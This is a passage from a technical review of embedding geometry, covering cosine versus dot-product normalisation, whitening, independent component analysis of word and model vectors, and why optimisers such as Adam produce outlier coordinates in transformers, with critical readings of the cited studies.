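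Similarly, they classify CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, as interchangeable because its training objective works in both directions. CLIP ranked the right image first for 30.5 per cent of captions with cosine, but for 25.8 per cent with the dot product. However, CLIP had been trained on normalised vectors, so there was no reason to expect its raw lengths to be useful.

### Choosing which side to normalise

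For tasks whose sides are not interchangeable, Feng and Watanabe also offer a way to choose whether to normalise the query or the document. They estimate how sharply the training loss curves in different directions, and divide the largest curvature by the smallest. A lower ratio should make training easier, so they choose the option that gives one. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, calculated before training.

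| Model | Query only | Document only | Better option in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 3.83 | 3.84 | Query only |
| RetroMAE | 6.96 | 6.92 | Document only |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.23 | 7.14 | Document only |

The rule was right for all three models, but random guessing would also get all three right one time in eight. For Contriever, the two ratios differ by only about 2 per cent, and Feng and Watanabe give no margin of error. RetroMAE's BEIR scores were also nearly tied, at 41.1 and 41.2.

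E5 is a harder case for the rule. With 82,000 training examples, normalising only the query gave better results on BEIR, but with 503,000 examples, normalising only the document did. A ratio calculated before training can't predict both outcomes. For recommendation and image classification, Feng and Watanabe used a different statistic, which compares how sensitive the loss is to each side's length. It predicted the wrong choice for the larger film dataset.

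They recommend letting the model learn how much to normalise when the right choice is unclear. The model then divides each vector by its length raised to a learned power, where 0 means no normalising and 1 means full normalising. The powers started at 0.5 and ended between 0.499 and 0.503, so the model learned almost nothing about how much to normalise. The method worked well for Contriever and RetroMAE, but Qwen with 503,000 examples scored 19.3 on BEIR, less than half its score with cosine. It is safer to compare the options on queries held back from training, with the loss scale tuned for each option.

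### Whitening before comparison

Normalising can't correct for some directions having much more variance than others, but whitening can. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a form of whitening based on a language model's output vectors, which it uses to score possible next tokens. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives the definition. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary, the causal inner product of u and v is

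⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Taking the causal inner product is the same as multiplying both vectors by Σ^(−½), which whitens them, and then taking an ordinary dot product. For example, if two uncorrelated axes have variances of 4 and 1, the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a cosine of 0.6 but a causal inner product of 4/4 − 1/1 = 0.

The measure is meant to make concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, perpendicular. Applying an invertible matrix that leaves the model's predictions unchanged does not affect the measure, and the same is true of the adjusted word-vector length that Oyama and colleagues derived.

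Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether this geometry helps carry concepts between languages. They took a concept's vector in one language, whitened it, rotated it to match a second language and reversed that language's whitening. They measured the cosine between the result and the concept's actual vector in the second language. As a control, they repeated the process with matrices that had the same variances but random directions.

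Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat no whitening in 50.3 per cent of cases, and the random version did so in 51.0 per cent. The difference was not significant (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from spectral regularisation, meaning that whitening weakens the strongest directions whatever they represent. But both versions raised the average cosine by only about 0.001, so there was hardly any benefit to explain. Whitening along random directions also would not reliably weaken the strongest ones.

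The test may also have used very weak whitening. To make the matrix easier to invert, Acharya and colleagues added 0.1 to the variance in every direction. If a model's output vectors have length 1 in 2,048 dimensions, the average variance per direction is about 0.0005, so adding 0.1 would cancel most of the whitening. The result is therefore evidence against this particular method of moving concepts between languages, but not a test of whether independent concepts are perpendicular.

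They also found that in 15 of the 17 models, concept vectors lay more in low-variance directions than random vectors did. Whitening gives those directions more weight, so it might help in other tasks. But the high-variance directions were slightly better for identifying parts of speech in six of eight models. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, a classifier was right 55 per cent of the time using the 10 per cent of directions with the most variance, and 51 per cent of the time using the 10 per cent with the least.

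*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from whitening. A sparse autoencoder trained on a model's output vectors found meaningful features only after the vectors were whitened. The paper supports this with examples but has no control with random directions.

Whitening can also make a score harder to inflate. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) uses it when testing whether an image's vector is a sum of parts, one for each concept. Suppose one of ten directions has a variance of 91 and the others each have a variance of 1. A reconstruction that gets only the high-variance direction right explains 91 per cent of the variance before whitening and 10 per cent afterwards.

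### Task scores and the meaning of axes

Contriever's improvement on BRIGHT from 7.4 to 12.7 shows that the length of a document's vector is useful for finding relevant documents. It does not show that any axis stands for a topic, because rotating all the vectors together would leave the score at 12.7. The human-judgement tests have the same limitation.

A task can provide evidence about axes if the method treats them individually. For example, a search program could keep only the ten largest coordinates of each vector. If it worked well on the native coordinates and much worse after a random rotation, the native axes would be special in some way. People would still have to inspect them to see whether they match recognisable concepts.

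## Independent component analysis: axes before and after normalising

The top words on a native axis or a principal component often have no common theme. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds many axes whose top words do share one, and in 2024 Yamagiwa and colleagues reported that normalising each word's vector improves these lists further. This is the most direct evidence that vector length makes axes harder to interpret, but part of the improvement may come from how they measured it.

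### From whitened vectors to independent axes

Researchers originally developed ICA to separate mixed signals, such as a recording of several people talking at once. Applying it to word vectors means assuming that each vector is a mixture of hidden features that vary independently across the vocabulary. To recover these features, ICA centres and whitens the vectors, then rotates them to make the coordinates as independent as possible.

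Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. If two coordinates are independent, knowing a word's value on one doesn't help predict its value on the other. Uncorrelated coordinates can still be related, for example by tending to be large in magnitude for the same words.

The search for this rotation relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that a sum of independent quantities tends to look more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves do. An axis that mixes several features should therefore look more like a bell curve than an axis that matches one feature. Suppose there are two independent features, each with a variance of 1 and an excess kurtosis of 6 (excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, the value for a bell curve). An axis at an angle θ to the first feature has an excess kurtosis of

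6 cos⁴θ + 6 sin⁴θ

The excess kurtosis is 6 at 0 degrees, 3.75 at 30 degrees, 3 at 45 degrees and 6 again at 90 degrees. The peaks show the directions of the features but not their order or which end of each axis is positive, so the order and signs of ICA axes are arbitrary. If both features were Gaussian, the excess kurtosis would be zero at every angle and no rotation would stand out.

The kurtosis here is measured along an axis, over all the words, but it also affects how sparse each word's vector is. In a table with a row for each word and a column for each axis, the fourth powers of the entries have the same total whether we add them by row or by column. Rotating whitened vectors changes neither the lengths of the rows nor the variances of the columns. So even without normalising, a rotation that raises the average kurtosis of the axes must also make the word vectors sparser by the kurtosis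 measure, at least in an average that gives long vectors more weight.

### Axes that recur across languages and models

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied independent component analysis to 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors. "Dishes", "meat" and "noodles" were among the words with the largest coordinates on one axis, and "cars" and "ferrari" were among those on another. "Ferrari" also had a large coordinate on an axis for Italian words, so two axes captured much of its meaning.

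They then kept only the ten largest coordinates of each word vector and set the rest to zero. On analogies about the capitals of well-known countries, the ICA vectors scored 0.90, compared with 0.37 for whitened principal components and 0.26 for whitening that keeps the axes near the originals. With all 300 coordinates, all the versions scored 0.97, because they differ only by a rotation.

The same kinds of axes appeared in different languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on word vectors for seven languages, then paired the axes that correlated most across translated words. The matched axes included first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. Searching 300 × 300 pairs of axes will produce some high correlations by chance, but the same search on principal components produced much weaker matches. They also found shared axes between word vectors and BERT,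 and between several image models. On BERT's axis for ships and the sea, "shore" had a large coordinate when it meant the coast and almost none in the phrase "shore up".

In a translation test with ICA axes paired across languages, the nearest word in the other language was the right translation for 19 per cent of English words. A rotation fitted directly to translation pairs scored 85 per cent, and principal components scored 1 per cent. Yamagiwa and colleagues describe ICA as comparable to the fitted methods, which was true only after they had distorted each language's vectors with a random matrix. The distortion lowered the fitted rotation's score to 19 per cent and left ICA's unchanged, but a fitted linear map that could also stretch the space still scored 55 per cent.

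ICA was unaffected by the distortion because whitening removes any stretching of the space and the last step finds the same axes whatever the starting rotation. For the same reason, ICA coordinates are unaffected by the rescaling that Steck and colleagues described, which changes a model's cosines but not its predictions.

### Splitting a cosine between axes

The 2024 paper uses GloVe vectors for 400,000 words, with 300 coordinates each. For "ultraviolet" and "light", the product of their coordinates on the spectrum axis is 0.535 × 0.554 = 0.296, or 61 per cent of their cosine. "Light" also has a coordinate of 0.230 on a boxing axis, where "welterweight" ranks highest, but that axis adds only 0.014 to the cosine because "ultraviolet" has little to do with boxing.

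The sparsity comes from the rotation, although the abstract attributes it to "normalized ICA-transformed embeddings". With both versions normalised, the five highest coordinates of "ultraviolet" account for 44 per cent of its squared length on the ICA axes and about 12 per cent on the principal axes. Even on the ICA axes, the other 295 coordinates account for more than half of the squared length.

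Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested how many of the products in a cosine are needed. For each pair of words, they added up only the largest products and checked how well the totals agreed with human similarity ratings. The table gives the average rank correlation over eight sets of word pairs and the average accuracy on 30 kinds of analogy.

| Products kept | Similarity, principal axes | Similarity, ICA | Analogies, principal axes | Analogies, ICA |
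|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Ten ICA products give most of the full similarity score but less than half of the full analogy score. With 50 products, ICA's advantage over principal axes nearly disappears. All the vectors in this test were normalised, so the test measures only the benefit of the rotation.

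Changing a single coordinate gives another kind of evidence about what an axis means. Yamagiwa and colleagues took an axis whose top words include "her", "wife" and "mother", and set the coordinate of "woman" on it to zero. The similarity of "woman" to "mother" fell from 0.632 to 0.467. Its similarity to "man" rose from 0.679 to 0.720, and "man" replaced "girl" as the word most similar to "woman".

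#### Which axes count as significant

Yamagiwa and colleagues decide which coordinates are large enough to interpret by comparing them with those of a random unit vector. In 300 dimensions, the random coordinates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√300, or 0.058. The 0.535 for "ultraviolet" is more than nine standard deviations from zero. Because there are 300 axes to search, the researchers multiply each p-value by 300, so a coordinate has to exceed about 0.21 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. "Ultraviolet" exceeds this threshold on the spectrum, chemistry and space axes. "Light" exceeds it on the spectrum and boxing axes and on one for function words.

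They use a similar test for products, based on the distribution of the product of two independent, normally distributed values. Its results can differ from those of the test for single words. For example, chemistry is significant for the pair "ultraviolet" and "light" but not for "light" alone.

The squared coordinates of any normalised 300-dimensional vector add up to 1, so they average 1/300 whatever their distribution. The reported variance of almost exactly 1/300 therefore doesn't support the theory. The histogram does look like a bell curve, but the p-values depend on its far tails, and ICA chooses axes for having heavy tails. A tiny p-value therefore shows that a coordinate is too large for a random direction, not that the axis has the right name.

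#### Axes shared by five models

Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, using 50,000 token vectors from each of the four transformers. They paired axes across the models by correlation and found more than 100 with a common meaning in all five. They found no such set among the principal components. They identified the shared meanings from heatmaps and top words and gave no numerical cut-off, so the count is approximate.

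Some of the labels also suggest a clearer concept than the top tokens support. The top tokens on a GPT-2 axis labelled "biology" include "to", "attracts", "in" and "specialized" as well as "genes". Nine of the top ten tokens on a Pythia axis labelled "exceptional" are occurrences of "special", so the axis may represent that word more than a concept.

### How length distorts the ranking of words

A word's coordinate on an axis can be ranked against other words' coordinates on that axis, or against the same word's coordinates on other axes. People use the first ranking when they name an axis. The second shows whether the axis is important to that word. Yamagiwa and colleagues plotted the two rankings against each other for the 150th axis and coloured each word by the length of its vector.

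Before normalising, a word with a long vector could rank near the top of the axis even when the axis was fairly unimportant to that word. Suppose a word has a whitened vector of length 30 and a coordinate of 3 on some axis. If its other coordinates are roughly normally distributed, they have a typical size of 30/√300 = 1.73, and about 12 of them will be larger than 3. A second word, with a vector of length 10 and a coordinate of 2.5, ranks lower on the axis, even though its other coordinates have a typical size of 0.58 and 2.5 is almost certainly its largest.

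| | Length | Raw coordinate | Normalised coordinate | Likely rank among the word's own axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long word | 30 | 3.0 | 0.10 | about 13th |
| Short word | 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1st |

The raw ranking puts the word with the longer vector first, although the axis accounts for a larger share of the shorter vector. Normalising reverses the order. In the GloVe plots, the effect of length disappeared after normalising, and the same happened for one axis in each of the four transformers.

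These plots show clearly that length affects the raw ranking, but normalising partly guarantees the improvement. Dividing a vector by its length keeps the ranking of a word's own coordinates the same and puts all words on the same scale, so a word with a high coordinate on the axis will nearly always be one for which that axis is important. The plots don't show whether people find the resulting lists easier to understand.

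### The word intrusion test

In a word intrusion test, a person sees the top words of an axis together with one word that doesn't belong, and tries to spot the intruder. If the top words are "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os", then "hamster" is easy to spot. Both papers by Yamagiwa and colleagues replace the person with a calculation:

score = average distance from the top five words to the intruder / average distance between the top five words

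The intruder is a word chosen at random from those that rank in the lower half of the axis and in the top tenth of some other axis. A higher score means the intruder is further from the top words.

In 2023, Yamagiwa and colleagues compared four sets of axes for the same whitened skip-gram vectors:

| Axes | Score |
|---|---|
| Kept near the originals | 1.04 |
| Principal axes | 1.13 |
| Varimax | 1.26 |
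| ICA | 1.57 |

The comparison is fair because the four sets differ only by a rotation. Rotation preserves the distance between any two words, so the scores can differ only because the axes select different words. On whitened data, the older varimax method chooses almost the same rotation as maximising the sum of the fourth powers, which amounts to maximising kurtosis. ICA scored higher using a function that grows more slowly than the fourth power. A few extreme words may have had too much influence on the varimax axes, so the highest kurtosis doesn't necessarily give the most readable axes.

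The 2024 test used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. It used ten intruders per axis and took the median score over all axes. ICA scored higher than principal component analysis, and normalising raised the scores of both. Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that normalising makes the axes easier to interpret.

But this time normalising changed the distances too, because the scoring formula measures distances between the vectors under test, whether raw or normalised. Suppose two top words have vectors of length 30 with a cosine of 0.5, and the intruder's vector has length 10 and a cosine of 0 with both. The raw distances are 30 between the top words and 31.6 to the intruder, for a score of 1.05. After normalising, the distances are 1 and 1.41, so the score for the same words rises by a third, to 1.41.

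Raw rankings favour long vectors, so the intruder will more often be shorter than the top words, which biases the comparison towards normalising. If the intruder were much longer, normalising would lower the score. The scores of the principal axes also rose, even though their top words remained hard to interpret. For example, one list begins "zhongshan", "solar", "optical", "shyh" and "electrics". We would expect such a rise if some of the improvement came from the distances. The test used only GloVe, so it gives no evidence that normalising makes the axes of transformers more readable.

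Human judges provide better evidence for ICA itself. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) trained word2vec vectors with 512 coordinates, mostly on news text, and tested both ends of every axis. Three people each tried to pick out an intruder shown with four top words. On average, they found it in 42 per cent of cases for ICA and 31 per cent for the native axes; guessing would give 20 per cent. Most ICA axes seemed readable at one end only. If every axis had one perfectly clear end and people guessed at the other, the score would be 60 per cent, so 42 per cent is better judged against 60 than against 100.

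Musil and Mareček linked each word to the component on which it had its largest coordinate. About 361 components were one-sided, meaning that more than 70 per cent of their linked words were at the same end. Musil and Mareček suspect that the others are mostly noise, since ICA returns as many components as the user requests even if the data contain fewer features. The readable components can be narrow and specific to the training text, such as an axis for the surnames of famous people called David. Components can also be combined. In vectors trained on fiction, multiplying each word's coordinate on a sound axis by its coordinate on an animal axis gave "growl", "barking" and "purr" the highest scores.

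Musil and Mareček ranked words by their raw ICA coordinates, so their result shows that ICA helps without normalising. Neither group showed people the raw and normalised lists for the same axes, which would test whether normalising helps further.

### How stable and independent the axes are

In theory, independent features that aren't normally distributed determine the ICA axes up to order and sign, but the algorithm starts from a random rotation and can return different axes on each run. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, ran ICA ten times on 300-dimensional word vectors and grouped similar axes from different runs. They scored each group by the average correlation between its axes minus their average correlation with axes outside the group. Only 118 of the 300 groups scored above 0.8 in English, 104 in Chinese and 64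 in Japanese.

They then compared the 118 most stable axes in each language, including some below 0.8 for Japanese and Chinese. They found 47 groups of matching axes, of which 26 covered all three languages. This supports the claim that some axes recur across languages, but only a minority of the axes did. Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched axes were similar enough, and agreed with one another only moderately more often than chance (70 per cent against 53).

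One likely reason for the instability is that the features of real words are not independent. In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) took each word's coordinates on two ICA axes, squared them and multiplied the squares, then averaged the products across words. Independent axes would give 1. An axis for dishes and one for beer gave 1.93, while the dishes axis and an axis whose top words include "statesman" and "astronomer" gave 0.99. Words such as "ribose" have large coordinates on both the DNA axis and the acid axis. ICA finds the most independent axes it can, but the theorem that guarantees they are unique assumes full independence.

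Whitening stretches directions in which the original vectors hardly vary, so the 0.485 for "ultraviolet" and "light" is a cosine in the whitened space, not GloVe's original cosine. The result also depends on which words enter the averages. For their skip-gram vectors in 2023, Yamagiwa and colleagues sampled words in proportion to frequency because this worked better than counting each word once when they kept only a few coordinates.

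### ICA on larger models

Kitano, Nishida and colleagues later found readable ICA axes in much larger models (*Beyond the Vocabulary*, 2026). They studied three models that process images and text, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. They showed each model 740 photographs covering 74 kinds of object and ran ICA on the vectors for small patches of the images. Some axes responded to broccoli or zebras, others to one corner of the image, and others to black regions.

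An axis counted as object-related if more than half of its top 100 patches showed the same kind of object. This test uses outside labels, so it avoids the problem with distances in the GloVe test. However, each photograph supplied more than 250 patches on average, so an axis could pass by responding to one object in a single photograph.

*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports more mixed results for text-embedding models. The top words were related to Finnish and translation when the data were English–Finnish sentence pairs, but had no clear theme for some other datasets.

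Liu and Han (2026) do normalise in *ICA Lens*, but at a different stage. They divide each residual-stream vector by its length before centring and whitening, to limit the influence of tokens with massive activations. On a million GPT-2 vectors, this raised the number of layers where the algorithm fully converged from 2 to 8 out of 12. Annotators gave confident labels to 127 of 150 randomly chosen components from GPT-2 and two models with about 2 billion parameters.

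The effect of normalising depends on whether it comes before or after whitening. Whitening changes the vectors' lengths, so vectors normalised before it have unequal lengths afterwards, and longer ones can still rank higher on an axis. Rotation preserves length, so normalising just before or just after it gives the same vectors. Liu and Han therefore show that normalising helps the algorithm find axes in a transformer, but not that it improves the ranking of words on those axes. Kitano and colleagues ranked patches by their raw coordinates. Their labelled photographs would allow a direct test of whether more axes pick out one kind of object when the same patches are ranked by normalised coordinates.

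## Training experiments: why some coordinates become larger than others

A few native coordinates of a transformer's residual stream grow so large that they dominate cosine similarity, although there is no theoretical reason for any of the coordinates to differ from the others. Researchers have looked for the cause by changing parts of the training procedure and measuring the resulting models.

### Why the native coordinates should be arbitrary

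Each block of a transformer reads from the residual stream through one set of weights and writes back through another. If h is a token's vector in the stream, the block turns it into

h + V f(Wh)

where W reads, V writes and f is whatever the block does in between. Now rotate the stream with a matrix R, and replace W with WRᵀ and V with RV. Because RᵀR changes nothing, the block produces

Rh + RV f(WRᵀRh) = R[h + V f(Wh)]

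This result is a rotated version of the old one. If we rotate every block, the input table and the output table in the same way, the model makes the same predictions with different coordinates.

Normalisation layers cause small exceptions: LayerNorm's subtraction of the average singles out one direction, and learned gains scale each axis separately.

If the axes were arbitrary, a feature would point in a random direction relative to them. In a space with 1,280 coordinates, each would typically be about 3 per cent (1/√1,280) of the feature's length. Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter model of that width and found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. They wanted to know why these values lined up with the stored axes, a separate question from what the values represent.

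### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues first removed the parts of normalisation that depend on the choice of coordinates. They trained a model whose normalisation layers did not subtract the average and used a single gain for all coordinates. It predicted text as well as the original, and its kurtosis was at least as high.

The researchers also found evidence against another possible cause, rounding. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating all the weights of a trained model hardly changed its predictions.

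They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation at each point where a block read or wrote. Both learned as well as the original and had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream. In the model with one shared rotation, however, the outliers reappeared when the researchers looked at the vectors on the axes the blocks used. With different rotations, the vectors entering the blocks had only slightly heavy tails.

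The outliers therefore follow the axes of the weights, and become large only when the layers share those axes. This led Elhage and colleagues to conclude provisionally, by elimination, that the outliers come from the optimiser, Adam, which adjusts each weight separately.

### How Adam depends on the stored axes

Training computes a gradient, which measures how the error would change if each weight changed. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam moves each weight in proportion to a running average of its gradient, divided by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. A weight with small but steady gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients.

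Suppose two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.1. Leaving out the sign and the learning rate, SGD's step is (1, 0.1), while Adam's first step is (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78). Adam's step on the new axes is again (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) on the old ones. The rotation doesn't change the problem, but Adam now moves only the first weight, while SGD would take the same step as before.

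Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that applying a fixed non-linear function to each gradient entry separately always creates this dependence on the axes. To test this, Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function, but with the query and key weights rotated in one copy. With SGD, the copies kept computing the same function, apart from rounding error. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56 per cent.

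These results show that Adam is sensitive to the choice of axes, but they don't show that it makes some coordinates large. Testing this requires comparing the kurtosis of models trained with different optimisers.

### Replacing Adam

In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near 0 under SGD with momentum, which averages past gradients without rescaling each weight's update separately. Adam reached the same training error in about one-sixteenth as many steps.

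*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found the same contrast in a model with 130 million parameters. It also tested RMSProp, which scales each weight's update using its squared gradients but does not average the gradients themselves. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
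| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The two SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others, so their perplexities cannot be fairly compared with the rest. OrthoAdam, the researchers' own method, rotates the gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step on the rotated axes and rotates the step back. This keeps Adam's speed while preventing its scaling from lining up with the stored axes.

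#### Separating OrthoAdam from the change to attention

The best-known result from this work is a fall in kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 for the first token in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, using both OrthoAdam and a change to attention called softmax-1. Ordinary softmax makes a token's attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to still has to attend to something, usually the first token. Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator, which allows the weights to add up to less than 1.

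Kaul and colleagues tested the two changes separately in models with about 130 million parameters. The table gives the kurtosis of the first token and of all other tokens.

| Changes | GPT-2 design, first | GPT-2 design, others | Llama 2 design, first | Llama 2 design, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Softmax-1 only | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam only | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
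| Both | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In the GPT-2 design, softmax-1 mainly affects the first token and OrthoAdam mainly affects the others. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention to the first token and outlier coordinates are unrelated problems. The Llama 2 results don't fit that conclusion, because OrthoAdam had no effect there until the researchers also changed the attention.

Normalisation also affects outliers. All the models in both tables had a single gain for all coordinates. When Kaul and colleagues gave each coordinate its own gain but kept OrthoAdam and softmax-1, kurtosis rose from 3 to 381. With LayerNorm it was 188. Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers can appear without separate gains. This experiment shows that separate gains can also bring them back when Adam's scaling no longer follows the stored axes, so Adam is only one cause of outliers.

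### How the optimiser and normalisation interact

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) changed both the optimiser and the architecture. They tested SOAP, which applies Adam's scaling on axes it learns from the gradients during training. They also built a block without the usual normalisation layers, using other means to keep training stable.

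Their kurtosis measure is different. It takes the typical size of each coordinate over many tokens, then compares the coordinates. It is 1 when all coordinates are equally large, and its maximum is the number of coordinates. These are the averages for models with 125 million parameters:

| Block | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| With gates added to attention | 28.8 | 16.7 |
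| Without the usual normalisation | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Either change greatly reduced the outliers of the standard block, and the two together nearly eliminated them. Lowering the learning rate or weakening Adam's scaling also reduced them. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the standard block's kurtosis exceeded 600, while that of the block without the usual normalisation stayed below 10. Both blocks learned equally well.

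#### Similar tokens and large coordinates

He and colleagues also derive an equation that links outliers to the crowding of vectors into a narrow range of directions. If we scale the vectors so that the average squared coordinate is 1, then

d × kurtosis + C = S

Here d is the number of coordinates, and S is the average squared dot product over all pairs of tokens. To find C, we average the product of two different coordinates over all tokens, square that average, and sum the results over all ordered pairs of different coordinates.

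Suppose every token has the vector (1, 1). Then S is 4, the kurtosis is 1 and C is 2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees can turn the vector into (1.41, 0). S is still 4, but the kurtosis is now 2 and C is 0. When tokens have similar vectors, the choice of axes determines how much of the similarity appears as large coordinates and how much as coordinates that vary together.

*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature*, a 2026 paper on image compression, offers a reason why Adam would favour large coordinates. It argues that an optimiser that scales each weight separately, as Adam does, is poor at spreading a shared pattern over many coordinates, so the pattern builds up in a few. It also proves that the main term in the growth of kurtosis is no larger with SOAP than with such an optimiser.

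In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues found that the layer with the most extreme outliers also had the most similar tokens, with an average correlation peaking above 0.8. This agrees with the equation but doesn't show which came first, because a coordinate that is large for every token also makes the tokens similar.

### Muon, and models that have already trained with Adam

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. It adjusts the averaged gradient so that the step is equally strong in every direction the gradient covers, and Singh shows that if the coordinates are rotated, the step rotates with them. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that developers have used Muon to train models with up to a trillion parameters, including Kimi K2, but that most open models were pretrained with Adam. Most of the models whose coordinates researchers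 study therefore probably have outliers caused partly by Adam.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a model using Muon, a single normalisation gain and an extra learned layer for the embeddings. The model had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for standard models. Because they combined all three changes, the figure doesn't measure the effect of Muon alone.

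Switching to Muon after training helps much less. In *S2D* (2026), Chavan, Lele and colleagues used Muon to fine-tune an image model trained with AdamW, and large outliers remained. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four of eight tasks, higher on two and about the same on two. A rotation-equivariant optimiser does not favour the stored axes, but it also does not specifically undo an existing alignment with them.

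### Outliers and token frequency

The optimiser can help explain why large values concentrate in single coordinates, but not what information those coordinates hold. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) examined two outlier coordinates in BERT, 308 and 381. The size of each correlated with the token's frequency in the training data much more strongly than the size of random coordinates did. The correlation was highest in the early layers for coordinate 308 and in the middle layers for coordinate 381.

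BERT relies on these two coordinates. Puccetti and colleagues disabled both by setting 48 of the model's 110 million parameters to zero. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5 to 58.4 per cent, while disabling two random coordinates had no effect. They also cite earlier work in which models recovered fully if researchers disabled the outliers before fine-tuning, so a model can learn to work without them.

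It is less clear how the outlier coordinates affect the prediction of common words. Macocco and colleagues found that outliers in most of the recent models they studied push predictions towards common words. But removing the outliers from BERT made it predict common words more often. This may be because the removal damaged BERT so badly that it defaulted to words that are likely in any context.

Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model or a speech model, and suggest this is because those models have very small vocabularies. But they did find outliers in an image model, which has no word vocabulary, so token frequency can't be the whole explanation. Token frequency also doesn't explain why the outliers align with the axes, since a direction that encodes frequency could point anywhere in the space.

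### Large coordinates that only rescale the others

A coordinate can also be useful because of its effect on normalisation. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, studied coordinates that are large for nearly every token. They found that these coordinates often had tiny normalisation gains, for example 0.006 when the average was about 1.

Suppose a token has 768 coordinates, one at 100 and the rest at 1 or −1. RMSNorm divides them all by 3.74, then multiplies the large coordinate by a gain of 0.006 and the others by a gain of 1.

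| Large coordinate before | Large coordinate after | Size of each other coordinate after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Doubling the large coordinate hardly changes its own output but halves all the others. The model can use it to scale the other outputs, even if the coordinate doesn't represent anything in the text.

This also suggests why separate gains might bring outliers back under OrthoAdam. A gain can suppress a volume control that lies on one native coordinate, but suppressing one spread evenly over all of them would suppress everything else too. Kaul and colleagues did not test this explanation.

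Qiu and colleagues tested whether the large values were necessary by training models with 2 billion parameters. When they capped every value at 100, training failed. With a cap of 1,000, training finished but predictions were slightly worse. They then gave the model another way to rescale its vectors, a small learned gate after each normalisation layer. In a model that already had gates in its attention, this cut the largest value from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved predictions, so rescaling is useful but doesn't require such large coordinates.

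High kurtosis is therefore weak evidence that a model's axes have meanings. A vector with one coordinate at 100 and 767 random coordinates drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1 has a kurtosis of about 660. This shows that at least one axis is special, but not that the axis represents a concept or that the other axes are special.

### Do models need particular axes?

Adam does benefit from some axes. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam did significantly worse at training a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 when all the model's weights were rotated together as one long vector. Elhage and colleagues rotated only the residual stream, and their models learned normally. Rotating all the weights also mixes weights from different layers, which may need very different step sizes.

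*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) supports this reading. Adam performed worse as rotations mixed larger groups of weights, but rotating only the weights that feed a single output unit did not significantly hurt performance. Adam's advantage seems to depend more on keeping different parts of the network separate than on the individual coordinates of the stream.

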